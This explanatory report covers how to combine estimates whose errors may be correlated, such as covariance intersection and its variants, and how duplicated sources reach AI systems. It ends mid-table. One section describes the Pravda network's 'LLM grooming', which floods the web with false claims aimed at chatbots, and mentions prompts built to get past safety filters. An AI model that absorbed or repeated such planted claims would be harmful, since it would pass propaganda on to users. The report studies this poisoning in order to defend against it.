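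Stations could instead send every raw measurement with a serial number, so that A could recognise its own. This works in a small network, but stations in a large one usually condense their measurements into an estimate before sending it, which loses the serial numbers. Forsling and colleagues write that it quickly becomes impossible to keep track of which sensor supplied which information.

### Covariance intersection

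In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed *covariance intersection*, a rule that requires no knowledge of the correlation. If x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, the combined estimate x and its uncertainty P are

P⁻¹ = w·P₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)·P₂⁻¹

x = P·(w·P₁⁻¹·x₁ + (1 − w)·P₂⁻¹·x₂)

where w is a number from 0 to 1. When the object has several coordinates, each P is a covariance matrix, a table with the variance for each coordinate on its diagonal, and P⁻¹ is its inverse. The rule differs from naive fusion only in the weights w and 1 − w. Because these add up to 1, information that is in both estimates counts once in total.

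Suppose one station locates a buoy precisely from east to west but poorly from north to south, with variances of 1 and 4 square metres. A second station has the opposite strengths, with variances of 4 and 1. In this example neither station's east–west errors are related to its own north–south errors, so each direction needs only simple arithmetic. From east to west, the two rules give:

naive fusion: 1/1 + 1/4 = 1.25, so the variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8

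covariance intersection with w = 0.5: 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625, so the variance is 1/0.625 = 1.6

The north–south calculation is the mirror image.

| Estimate | East–west variance | North–south variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First station | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second station | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Naive fusion | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Covariance intersection | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Both rules put the buoy in the same place and differ only in the stated uncertainty. From east to west, each gives the first station 80% of the weight and the second 20%.

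The actual east–west variance of this estimate is 0.8 + 0.32c, where c is the covariance between the stations' east–west errors and can be anywhere from −2 to 2. The variance therefore lies between 0.16 and 1.44. Naive fusion's figure of 0.8 is too small whenever c is positive, but 1.6 is always large enough. Although 1.6 is more than the east–west maximum, the worst possible correlation produces a variance of exactly 1.6 along the north-east diagonal.

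The general proof uses the same idea. Covariance intersection is equivalent to enlarging both covariance matrices, by dividing the first by w and the second by 1 − w, and then combining the estimates as if they were independent. Forsling and colleagues show that this enlargement is enough to cover every possible correlation. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a better bound for two estimates when their correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection is still safe but may not give the best bound.

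Engineers usually choose w to minimise the total variance. Equal weights are simpler but can make the result worse than one of the inputs. If one station has variances of 1 and 1 and the other has 10 and 0.5, equal weights give a total of 2.48, compared with 2 for the first station alone. In a robot-mapping system, *Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (2026) found that equal weights worked about as well as optimised ones. However, using a single weight for the whole map weakened a robot's information about places that no other robot had observed.

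### Why two single numbers gain nothing

With one coordinate, covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the two estimates' precisions, so the result is never more precise than the more precise estimate. If the variances are 1 and 4, the best weight is w = 1, which keeps the first estimate and ignores the second. If both variances are 1, as in an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), the result has a variance of 1 whatever the weight.

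This is reasonable because the second number might be a copy of the first. The two stations that observed the buoy cannot have copied each other, since their estimates are accurate in different directions. Combining their estimates improves the result because each supplies information the other lacks.

If the three shore stations had used covariance intersection to estimate the ship's position along the channel, none of them would ever have calculated a typical error below 30 metres. This would have prevented the false figure of 4.7 metres, but it would also have ruled out the 17.3 metres that three independent measurements justify.

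### Using partial knowledge

Engineers usually know something about how the errors in two estimates are correlated. *Split covariance intersection* assumes that they can divide each estimate's error into a part known to be independent of the other estimate's error and a part that may be correlated with it. The method enlarges only the covariance of the second part.

This helps even when each estimate is a single number. In the earlier example of analysts who read company memos, each report had a variance of 25, of which 9 came from the memo and 16 from the analyst's reading errors. Suppose nobody knows whether two analysts used the same memo, but their reading errors are independent. With equal weights of 0.5, the variance of each report becomes 16 + 9/0.5 = 34, and combining the two reports gives a variance of 17.

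| Method | Stated typical error for two reports |
|---|---|
| Naive fusion | £3.5m |
| Split covariance intersection | £4.1m |
| Covariance intersection | £5.0m |

The middle figure is right if the analysts shared a memo and conservative if they did not. But this depends on their reading errors being independent. If both analysts were runs of one language model whose reading errors had a correlation of 0.72, as in Bara's experiment, the actual typical error from two readings of the same memo would be £4.8 million.

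Other variants use different knowledge about how the errors are correlated. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) extends the split method to errors whose correlation is known, such as a disturbance that affects every station's prediction. Inverse covariance intersection, developed in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection* (Noack, Sijs and colleagues), assumes that all the correlation comes from information the stations have in common. For the buoy, it gives variances of about 1.18, compared with 0.8 for naive fusion and 1.6 for ordinary covariance intersection.

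*Overlapping Covariance Intersection* (Pedroso, Batista and Heemels, 2026) addresses a case in which several sources each provide some information about the correlation. In its example, a vehicle measures its distance from two neighbours and receives each neighbour's estimate of its own position. In earlier methods, each neighbour would send its estimate and an upper limit on its own error. In the paper's method, each vehicle also keeps an upper limit on the *joint* error of itself and its neighbours, which restricts how strongly their errors can be correlated.

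The receiving vehicle then has several overlapping limits on the correlations and looks for the combination with the smallest worst-case error that satisfies them all. The limits don't have to be exact, whereas partitioned covariance intersection, an earlier method for using detailed correlations, needed exact values for some pairs of estimates and treated the rest as completely unknown.

A companion paper, *A Unified Family-optimal Solution to Covariance Intersection Problems with Semidefinite Programming* (2026), shows that ordinary and split covariance intersection are special cases of this problem, and that standard optimisation software can solve all three. The software finds the best bound within a convenient family, but a better bound may exist outside that family.

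### Averaging probabilities and beliefs

Covariance intersection describes uncertainty with variances, but some estimates come as full probability distributions. A tracker might give a ship a 60% chance of being in one harbour and a 40% chance of being in another. *Geometric averaging* combines two distributions p₁ and p₂ by multiplying their powers:

p(x) is proportional to p₁(x)ʷ × p₂(x)¹⁻ʷ

For normal distributions, this is the same as covariance intersection. For yes-or-no questions, it averages the log odds. Two reports that each justify 70% confidence give a combined 70%, whether they are copies or fully independent.

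Geometric averaging counts a shared source once but underweights evidence that appears in only one report. Suppose two newspapers carry a news agency's story that a factory will close, which alone justifies odds of 7 to 3. One newspaper has also checked with the suppliers, which doubles its odds to 14 to 3. The correct combined probability is 82.4%. Multiplying the newspapers' odds as if they were independent gives 91.6%, because the story counts twice. Geometric averaging with equal weights gives 76.7%, because the story counts once but the check gets only half its proper weight.

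When the distributions are not normal, geometric averaging also lacks a general guarantee that its stated uncertainty is large enough. Forsling and colleagues call it a "common misconception" that the method inherits the guarantee of covariance intersection. Researchers have not settled what a conservative estimate would mean for arbitrary distributions, or how to describe every way two distributions might depend on each other. Engineers still use geometric averaging. *Distributed Poisson multi-Bernoulli filtering via generalized covariance intersection* (Garcia-Fernandez and Battistelli, 2026) applies it to stations that track many objects at once, with an approximation that makes the powers easier to calculate.

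Thierry Denoeux's *cautious rule* combines belief functions, which let a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. Suppose one report assigns 0.7 support to the factory's closure and leaves 0.3 uncommitted, while another assigns 0.6 and leaves 0.4. The standard rule for independent evidence multiplies the uncommitted parts, so the combined support is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. In this simple case, the cautious rule keeps the stronger support, 0.7. It assumes that both sources are reliable and that each leaves some belief uncommitted, but their evidence can overlap.

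Repeating a report does not change the result under the cautious rule or covariance intersection. Shao and colleagues point out that counting only the first report from each source has the same property. But that rule discards the later reports, while the other two methods take them into account.

### The cost of caution

Covariance intersection has to allow for extreme correlations that seldom occur in practice. Forsling and colleagues measured the effect by running their road-junction simulation 1,000 times. At each moment they divided the squared error by the stated variance and averaged the results. An average of 1 means the stated uncertainty is right, a higher one means overconfidence, and a lower one means too much caution.

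Naive fusion scored far above 1 while the van was turning. Covariance intersection was too cautious, scoring well below 1, and inverse covariance intersection was also too cautious, but less so. A fourth method, which subtracts the most information the two estimates could have in common, stayed close to 1 most of the time, but it has no general guarantee.

The methods located the van about equally well for most of the journey, but naive fusion's errors grew at the turn. In this simulation, the drawback of covariance intersection was mainly that it overstated the margin of error. Overstated margins can still lead to waste, for example if a satellite makes an unnecessary manoeuvre to avoid debris. Applying covariance intersection repeatedly to a moving object can also widen the margins more than necessary.

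The results depend on how often the vehicles communicate. Forsling and colleagues note that even naive fusion may score close to 1 if the vehicles rarely exchange estimates. They recommend simulating a system before choosing a method, and for this one they would choose inverse covariance intersection or the subtraction method.

### What carries over to text

Bara applies the same division to AI systems. An aggregator can add up the full weight of reports known to be independent. If the reports are dependent in a known way, it can use a statistical model, and if their dependence is unknown, it should combine them conservatively. A record of lineage can provide the kind of partial knowledge that overlapping covariance intersection uses. For instance, knowing that two reports drew on different documents rules out one cause of correlation.

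But questions put to a collection of documents often have a single answer, such as a revenue figure or whether a factory will close. If two reports address such a question and the dependence between them is completely unknown, covariance intersection allows no more confidence than the better report justifies alone. Combining reports can help more when they cover different matters. The two audit summaries described earlier, for example, complement each other as the two stations' observations of the buoy do.

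The guarantee also depends on the uncertainty stated for each input. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that the combined uncertainty is large enough if each input's stated uncertainty is large enough. Suppose two estimates each have a stated variance of 1 but an actual variance of 4. Covariance intersection will give a combined variance of 1, although the actual variance could be as high as 4. An engineer can measure a sensor's error by testing it on an object in a known position, but documents rarely include a margin of error. Asking a language model to supply the missing margins would not solve this, because models' intervals tend to be too narrow, as shown in the coverage tests described earlier.

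Changing how estimates are weighted cannot remove a bias they all share. If the three shore stations took their own positions from a chart that was off by 50 metres, each would misplace the ship by 50 metres in the same direction, and so would any weighted average of their estimates. Engineers who suspected a fault could widen every stated uncertainty, and covariance intersection would preserve the wider margin, but the estimated position would still be wrong. To correct the error, they would need a measurement that did not rely on the chart, such as a satellite fix.

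## How do copies of one source reach an AI system?

An AI system can receive copies of one source because reporters rewrite agency stories, researchers publish one trial several times, and the system may save its own answer and later retrieve it as if it were new. Nobody designed these routes and few people record them, so they are harder to trace than the links between sensor stations. Engineers design those links, so they can work out how a measurement might travel back to where it started.

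### Agency copy and official statements

News agencies sell stories for other outlets to reprint, so much of this copying is open and legitimate. As noted earlier, 18.9% of a large sample of English-language articles had a near-copy in another outlet, which gives a rough idea of the scale. The share of articles with a common origin is probably higher, because software that compares wording can miss a press release that a reporter has thoroughly rewritten.

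Official statements spread in the same way. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), describes a July 2026 claim by Russia's defence ministry that its forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says they had not. The state outlets TASS and Sputnik both carried the claim, so a search could return two reports that both originated with the ministry, which had an obvious interest in announcing a victory.

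GDI asked two models whether Russia had taken the village. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing that ministry. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, answered yes and named the ministry as its source, but gave no warning. GDI put the question to Mistral eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

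### The Pravda network

Some publishers deliberately republish the same reports on many sites. The Pravda network had about 150 sites in early 2025. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* quotes a description of the network's outlets as "seemingly independent websites".

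The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Decoder reports that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Such low traffic fits the suspicion that chatbots are the intended audience. In this tactic, which researchers call *LLM grooming*, a publisher releases false claims in bulk in the hope that developers will train models on them or that chatbots' search tools will find them.

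NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and included in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 prompts. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually without endorsing the claim.

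They attribute most of these citations to *data voids*, which are topics that reliable outlets have barely covered. Nearly all the citations followed narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. If grooming had worked, they argue, Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to many kinds of questions. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that even innocently worded prompts had produced misinformation.

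*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) also reports low rates, from a much larger test with 6,000 questions, five models and nearly 90,000 answers. GDI found high rates, but it chose only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly covered.

| Study | What the questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
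| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on the network's claims, some widely debunked and some obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% matched the narrative, and fewer on ordinary questions |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim |

The studies also define repetition differently. GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then challenged it. Mistral presented the claim as true in about 34% of all its answers, and Claude did so in about 20%. Greene and Shapiro's low rate is the best guide for someone asking an ordinary question about the war. GDI's result is more relevant to an analyst who asks about an obscure village.

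Deliberate flooding can take advantage of thin coverage. According to an article in Lawfare, repetition across fringe outlets fills data voids with material that AI systems then reinforce. Inventing an event also creates a data void, because reliable outlets rarely report that something did not happen.

None of these comparisons shows how much the number of copies matters. If thin coverage is the main cause, one site might have nearly the same effect as 150, because a search would find nothing else in either case. Counting the 150 sites as one report would then help little, because that report would still be the only one available.

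GDI tried a different remedy by giving Claude's search a list of 191 sites to exclude. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13), though the sample was too small to rule out an effect. Other sites may have carried the same claims.

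A model can also repeat a claim without naming its source. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos checked 3,000 answers from five models for claims from a sanctioned Russian propaganda organisation. Demos found that 31% of the answers used the organisation's narratives without mentioning where they came from. Anyone who quotes such an answer passes on the claim with no visible origin.

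### Circular citation

A claim can even end up cited as evidence for itself. Suppose a Wikipedia editor adds an unsourced sentence about a factory's closure, a journalist repeats it in an article, and another editor then cites that article as the source. A search would find an encyclopedia and a newspaper that agree, although neither has any evidence beyond the first editor's unsourced sentence.

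DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents part of such a route. DFRLab, which researches disinformation, and the Finnish company CheckFirst found that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites. These citations could bring material from sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik into Wikipedia under another name. The investigators also found the network's content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, so a reader might find the same state outlet's story in an encyclopedia, on a news site and in a chatbot's answer.

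The frequency of circular citation is hard to measure because the final citation makes the claim look properly sourced. Wikipedia's prominence in AI answers gives some idea of how far a circular claim could spread. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of 12 languages. Wikipedia also ranked first in an English-language audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), with about 3.6% of all citations.

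### Pages written by AI

Publishers can now produce rewrites with little effort. In 2024 NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories from a network of 167 sites that used AI to generate content. Sites with names such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" posed as American local newspapers, according to NewsGuard's findings as reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Kyiv Independent reported that the chatbots repeated Russian propaganda 32% of the time and cited the fake sites as if they were credible. The chatbots were therefore citing articles that other AI systems had helped to produce.

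To measure how often AI systems cite AI-written pages, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four AI search services 712 ordinary questions about politics, health and the environment. They then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through a program that detects AI writing. About 16% of the pages appeared to be AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

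The true share may be higher. The researchers tested the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If AI wrote all of those articles, the detector missed 31% of them.

A page that a model writes from existing articles repeats those sources, but an AI-written page can also be an original source, as when a reporter conducts new interviews and asks a model to write them up. The 16% therefore measures how often AI systems cite AI writing, but how much of that writing only repeats other sources is unknown.

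### One trial, several papers

Scientists often have good reasons to publish more than one paper from a study. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, explain that a clinical trial may lead to a primary report, followed by papers on particular groups of patients, safety or longer-term results. For example, STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, led to a primary report and a later analysis. ARISE was a separate trial of the same drug, so someone who finds the two STRIVE papers and the ARISE report has three papers but only two studies.

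The later STRIVE paper may still contain useful information, as a second analysis of the same data. But if chance had made STRIVE's results unusually favourable, both papers would share that error.

Duplication is more harmful when authors conceal it. For *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997) searched for trials of ondansetron, a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery. They found 84 published reports, but 23 came from nine trials. The reports seemed to cover 11,980 patients who had received the drug, 39% more than the real number of 8,645.

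The duplicates were hard to spot. Four pairs of reports on identical trials had no authors in common, and one trial appeared in two languages. Some duplicates gave different patient numbers from the original or mixed in data from another trial. The researchers had to write to authors and the manufacturer to confirm suspected duplicates.

They then calculated how duplication affected a *meta-analysis*, which statistically combines several studies. Their measure was the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must receive the drug to prevent one from vomiting within 24 hours, so a lower number means a more effective drug.

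| Reports included | Number needed to treat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 reports of trials published only once | 9.5 | 6.9 to 15 |
| 3 original reports of trials published repeatedly | 3.9 | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| All 19 original reports | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.9 |
| The 19 originals and 6 duplicates | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.6 |

Adding the duplicates narrowed the interval, as double counting normally does. It also moved the estimate from 6.4, the figure from the original reports, to 4.9, and the new interval excluded 6.4. Tramèr and colleagues describe this change as a 23% overestimate of the drug's effectiveness. It occurred because the trials published repeatedly were those with the best results.

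Favourable results were copied more often, which biased the answer itself. Copying unrelated to the results would mainly have caused false confidence. News could be biased in the same way if outlets reprint dramatic stories more often than dull ones. The size of the effect will vary. This study covered one drug in the 1990s, and all the duplicated trials had the same sponsor.

In *Chapter 5* of the Cochrane Handbook, a manual for systematic reviews of medical research, Li, Higgins and Deeks state that the unit of interest is the study rather than the report. Reviewers must therefore identify and link multiple reports of the same study. Krishna and colleagues point out that reviewers should also keep the useful information from each report. Counting only the first report from each origin would discard the later STRIVE analysis.

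### What a search returns

AI search services often draw on a small group of sites. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the 20 most cited news sources accounted for 67.3% of news citations by OpenAI's models, 31.9% by Google's and 28.5% by Perplexity's. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared citations with web traffic and found that in 67% to 86% of countries, AI systems cited a narrower set of outlets than people visited.

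Ownership can also influence which sites an AI search service cites. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 24.4% of citations by Wenxin, the AI search service of the Chinese company Baidu, went to sites that Baidu owned or was closely affiliated with. That was 13.7 times the share these sites received on other services.

When citations are concentrated on a few sites, several AI systems are more likely to rely on the same page and repeat the same mistake. Concentration does not measure double counting, however, because one site can publish evidence from many sources, as when a government website hosts separate surveys by different agencies. Pages spread across many sites may also share one source, as the Pravda network shows. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of citations but contained only 2.9% of the AI-written pages, so an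 aggregator that avoided the most popular sites to gain variety could end up with more machine-written text.

Repetition within a single set of search results is closer to the problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 questions from a test that gives a model 15 passages or images per question. In 52% of the questions that could be assessed, at least two of the 15 items each supplied the same required fact on its own. Searches favour such repetition because they select the items most relevant to the question, and a restatement of a relevant passage is usually relevant too.

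These repetitions occurred within long documents, for example when a report showed a figure in a chart and repeated it in the text. They do not indicate how often a web search returns several rewrites of one news story. A language model made the original annotations, but two human reviewers checked a sample and concluded that the model had missed copies more often than it had invented them.

The study also shows how repetition can mislead someone who tests what an answer depends on. When the researchers hid the passage that the test's designers had marked as the source of a fact, models often still answered correctly if a copy remained elsewhere. For 41% to 56% of the questions that a model had first answered correctly, it still answered correctly after this step but failed once the researchers hid every copy. The factory matrix had the same weakness when an analyst dropped only one of several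 rewrites.

### Copies in a system's own memory

Many AI assistants save notes from past conversations and search them when a user returns. If an assistant retrieves a note, summarises it and saves the summary, its memory then contains two records from one source. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) call the extra prominence a claim gains this way *memory echo*. In one of their examples, a user asks for low-carb frozen vegetables, but repeated notes about an earlier keto bar recommendation crowd out the newer information and change the assistant's choice.

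The researchers tested four memory systems on 190 questions. They planted an old answer in each memory and compared three histories. In the first, the system only stored the old answer. In the second, it also retrieved the answer six times without saving anything. In the third, it retrieved the answer six times and saved a new version each time. They then added a verified correction to all three.

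A score from 0 to 1 measured how much of the search results the old answer and its descendants occupied, giving more weight to higher positions. Retrieval alone left the score at about 0.39, the same as storage alone. Saving new versions raised it to 0.93. The correction brought it down to about 0.70, and it was still about 0.65 after 30 more searches in which the system saved nothing.

The repetition also affected the answers. In the third history, the model gave the old answer in 20% to 23% of cases despite the correction, and it was right 64% to 68% of the time. In the other two histories, it never gave the old answer and was right 98% of the time. The researchers planted the old answers, so these figures do not measure how often repeated saving happens in everyday use.

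Their remedy gives each group of related records only one place in the results, removes records that a verified correction has replaced, and tells the model to rely on the correction. Across the histories with repeated retrieval or saving, this raised one model's accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0%. With only the first two steps, accuracy was 63.7%, because they removed old material without ensuring that the model used the right answer. The method also relied on the test to supply labels recording each note's ancestry. In a separate test where the correction was missing or unreliable, the remedy reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%.

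## Do language models give repeated evidence too much weight?

Many language models give repeated evidence too much weight, especially when nothing in the prompt indicates that several reports share an origin. But the strongest models combine reports almost perfectly when the prompt describes in exact numbers how the reports depend on each other. Some models can identify a shared origin when asked about it, but don't account for it when they weigh the evidence.

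### Three reprints of one claim

Metales and colleagues measured the effect of reprints on four models. They used 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not check them against their training. The models judged each claim true or false, and accepted almost none without a report. The table shows the share they accepted after reading one report, three identical reports from different invented news outlets, or three differently worded reports.

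| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

Adding two reprints that contained nothing new moved Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two smaller models, from generally rejecting claims to generally accepting them. Gemini Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so reprints could hardly raise its acceptance rate. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the reprints made them more likely to accept claims without making them better at telling true from false.

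Gemini Pro's increase from 64% to 76% could be due to chance, but the choice between only "true" and "false" had hidden much of the effect. When the researchers also allowed "unsure" as an answer, the model's share of "true" answers rose from 11% with one report to 59% with three reprints.

The number of outlets also mattered. When all three reprints came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. With ten reprints, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. The models therefore were not simply making the same mistake as the reader in the factory example, who multiplies in a likelihood ratio for each report.

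### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Identical wording strongly suggests copying, and paraphrasing removes that clue. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested paraphrases with GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other.

Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then supplied up to ten documents that all opposed it. These were either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single one. On a random sample of 200 questions, all four models changed their answers more often after reading paraphrases:

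| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Naphade concludes that the models mistake repetition for consensus. However, the questions had on average fewer than five documents on each side, so many did not have ten distinct opposing documents, while a model can paraphrase one document any number of times. If the paraphrased sets were longer, their length could explain part of the difference.

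The two sets also differed in style, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and people or organisations had published the distinct documents on the web. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites earlier research in which models preferred text generated by language models.

Distinct documents were more effective than paraphrases in small numbers, and paraphrases overtook them only as the sets grew. Answers that changed did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that paraphrases keep adding weight than that they are inherently more persuasive than distinct documents.

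Repetition had less influence when the model began with one document on each side. Llama-3.1-70B then gave distinct documents relatively more weight, although some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. Naphade suggests that search systems should deliberately retrieve opposing documents, but this would help little in the data voids described earlier.

Schuster and colleagues tested how models weigh repetition against the credibility of sources. They created 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and attributed the tables to invented sources. They tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. All 13 gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without. Most also gave more weight to tables from government agencies and newspapers than to tables from individuals and social media users.

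Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. This is a more serious error than extra confidence in the same answer, because it changed which answer the model chose. Additional training reduced the bias by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original source preferences, so developers can reduce the bias without making a model treat all sources alike.

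### The same words in more pieces

A model may give one document extra weight even if nobody has copied it. Retrieval software often splits long documents into passages. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that this splitting affects the model's answer.

Researchers gave a model four 40-word passages from one document, either as one 160-word record or as four separate records, with the same words in the same order. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer the passages supported and to the opposite answer. Across four small open-weight models and two sets of questions, splitting the record raised the supported answer's share by 10 to 33 percentage points.

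The models also made the opposite mistake. When the four passages came from four separate documents, merging them into one record lowered the supported answer's share by 9 to 32 points. A system that merges too many passages can therefore discard real corroboration.

Extra headings or separators might have caused the change, so the researchers repeated the test with six labelled slots in every prompt and the same total length. The text filled either one slot or four, and it still had more influence in every comparison when it was split across four.

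The passages' content also mattered, but their division into records had the larger effect in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. For the model Qwen3-8B on one set of claims, expanding a single record from 40 to 160 words raised the supported answer's share by 14 points, and splitting those 160 words into four records raised it by another 26. A long report could therefore outweigh a short one partly because the software cuts it into more pieces.

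Repetition has much less effect on some tasks. Liu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ross and colleagues in which models answered questions about fictional material. Diverse documents greatly improved the answers, but duplicates and paraphrases hardly helped. A second copy adds little when a model only has to find a fact. The errors in the other experiments arose when models had to decide whether to believe a claim or which side to favour.

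### One trial counted as two

Medical papers are a harder test because two papers from one trial can differ in their authors, wording and results. Krishna and colleagues gave models a medical claim and a first report supporting it, then added either a later paper from the same trial or a paper from a separate trial. They used trial registrations and other records to check which trial each paper came from.

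The researchers tested two abilities in separate calls, so a model had no access to its earlier answers. In the recognition task, it received both possible additions and had to identify the one with independent evidence. In the aggregation task, it received only one addition, assessed all the evidence and indicated whether the new paper provided independent corroboration.

In the original study, the researchers tested this distinction on three groups of papers, which they call clinical families, about drugs for migraine, asthma and kidney disease. They later added two families, on HIV treatment and lung cancer. For these two, they also tried a version of the aggregation task that supplied study identifiers and told the model to group reports by trial. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

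| Family | Identified the separate trial | Credited the same trial's second paper as independent | Same, with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| Asthma | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| Kidney disease | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| HIV treatment | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lung cancer | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

GPT-5.5 thus had the information and the ability to tell the trials apart, but usually did not apply the distinction unless the prompt told it to. It did recognise literal repetition, reporting a duplicate or no change in all 45 control calls, which added either an exact repeat or nothing. Grouping did not stop it from crediting the separate trial, which it did in every call.

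The other four models were smaller and less consistent. Qwen3-4B identified the separate trial in all three original families, but it counted the same trial twice in both families where its aggregation answers were usable, and grouping did not help. With grouping, Ministral-3-8B went from five errors in five calls to none in the lung cancer family. Gemma and Llama did not reliably identify the separate trial when the researchers switched the order of the options. Many of the smaller models' answers did not follow the required format, so several comparisons have no result.

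The small number of families limits what these figures can establish. The 15 errors in 15 calls on the original families are repeated answers to three questions, not 15 separate confirmations, so Krishna and colleagues treat each family as one case. They also selected the families to make the contrast clear, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary medical searches.

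The wording of the two tasks may explain much of the gap. The recognition prompt specified that a follow-up or secondary analysis of the same study was not independent. The ordinary aggregation prompt did not, so GPT-5.5 may have treated any other paper that agreed as "independent corroboration."

Two further tests support this explanation. In the kidney disease family, GPT-5.5 avoided the error in all five calls when given the general rule that reports from one trial do not corroborate each other. In an exploratory test on treatments for septic shock, the prompt gave the rule but no group labels, and the model handled all 20 calls correctly, so with the rule it could work out which papers belonged together without labels. The rule did not help Qwen in the kidney disease family.

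The study mainly measured whether GPT-5.5 marked a paper as independent. It therefore shows that the model misclassified the evidence, but not how far this raised its confidence in the medical claim. Some increase in confidence could be legitimate, because a second paper from the same trial can add detail that strengthens a conclusion. The wrong label could still mislead a person or program that used it to count studies.

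### Recognising a cue and using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found a similar gap between recognition and use. The researchers wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which reports conflicted about a fact, such as an item's location, and gave them to 13 models. They changed one feature at a time, such as whether the reports came from separate observations or a shared one, and measured how far the models' choices shifted.

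The researchers tested recognition most directly with the sources' track records. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models which source had the better record and which answer the evidence supported. They then swapped the records. The table shows results for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

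| Model | Identified the better record | Shift after swapping records | Shift due to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
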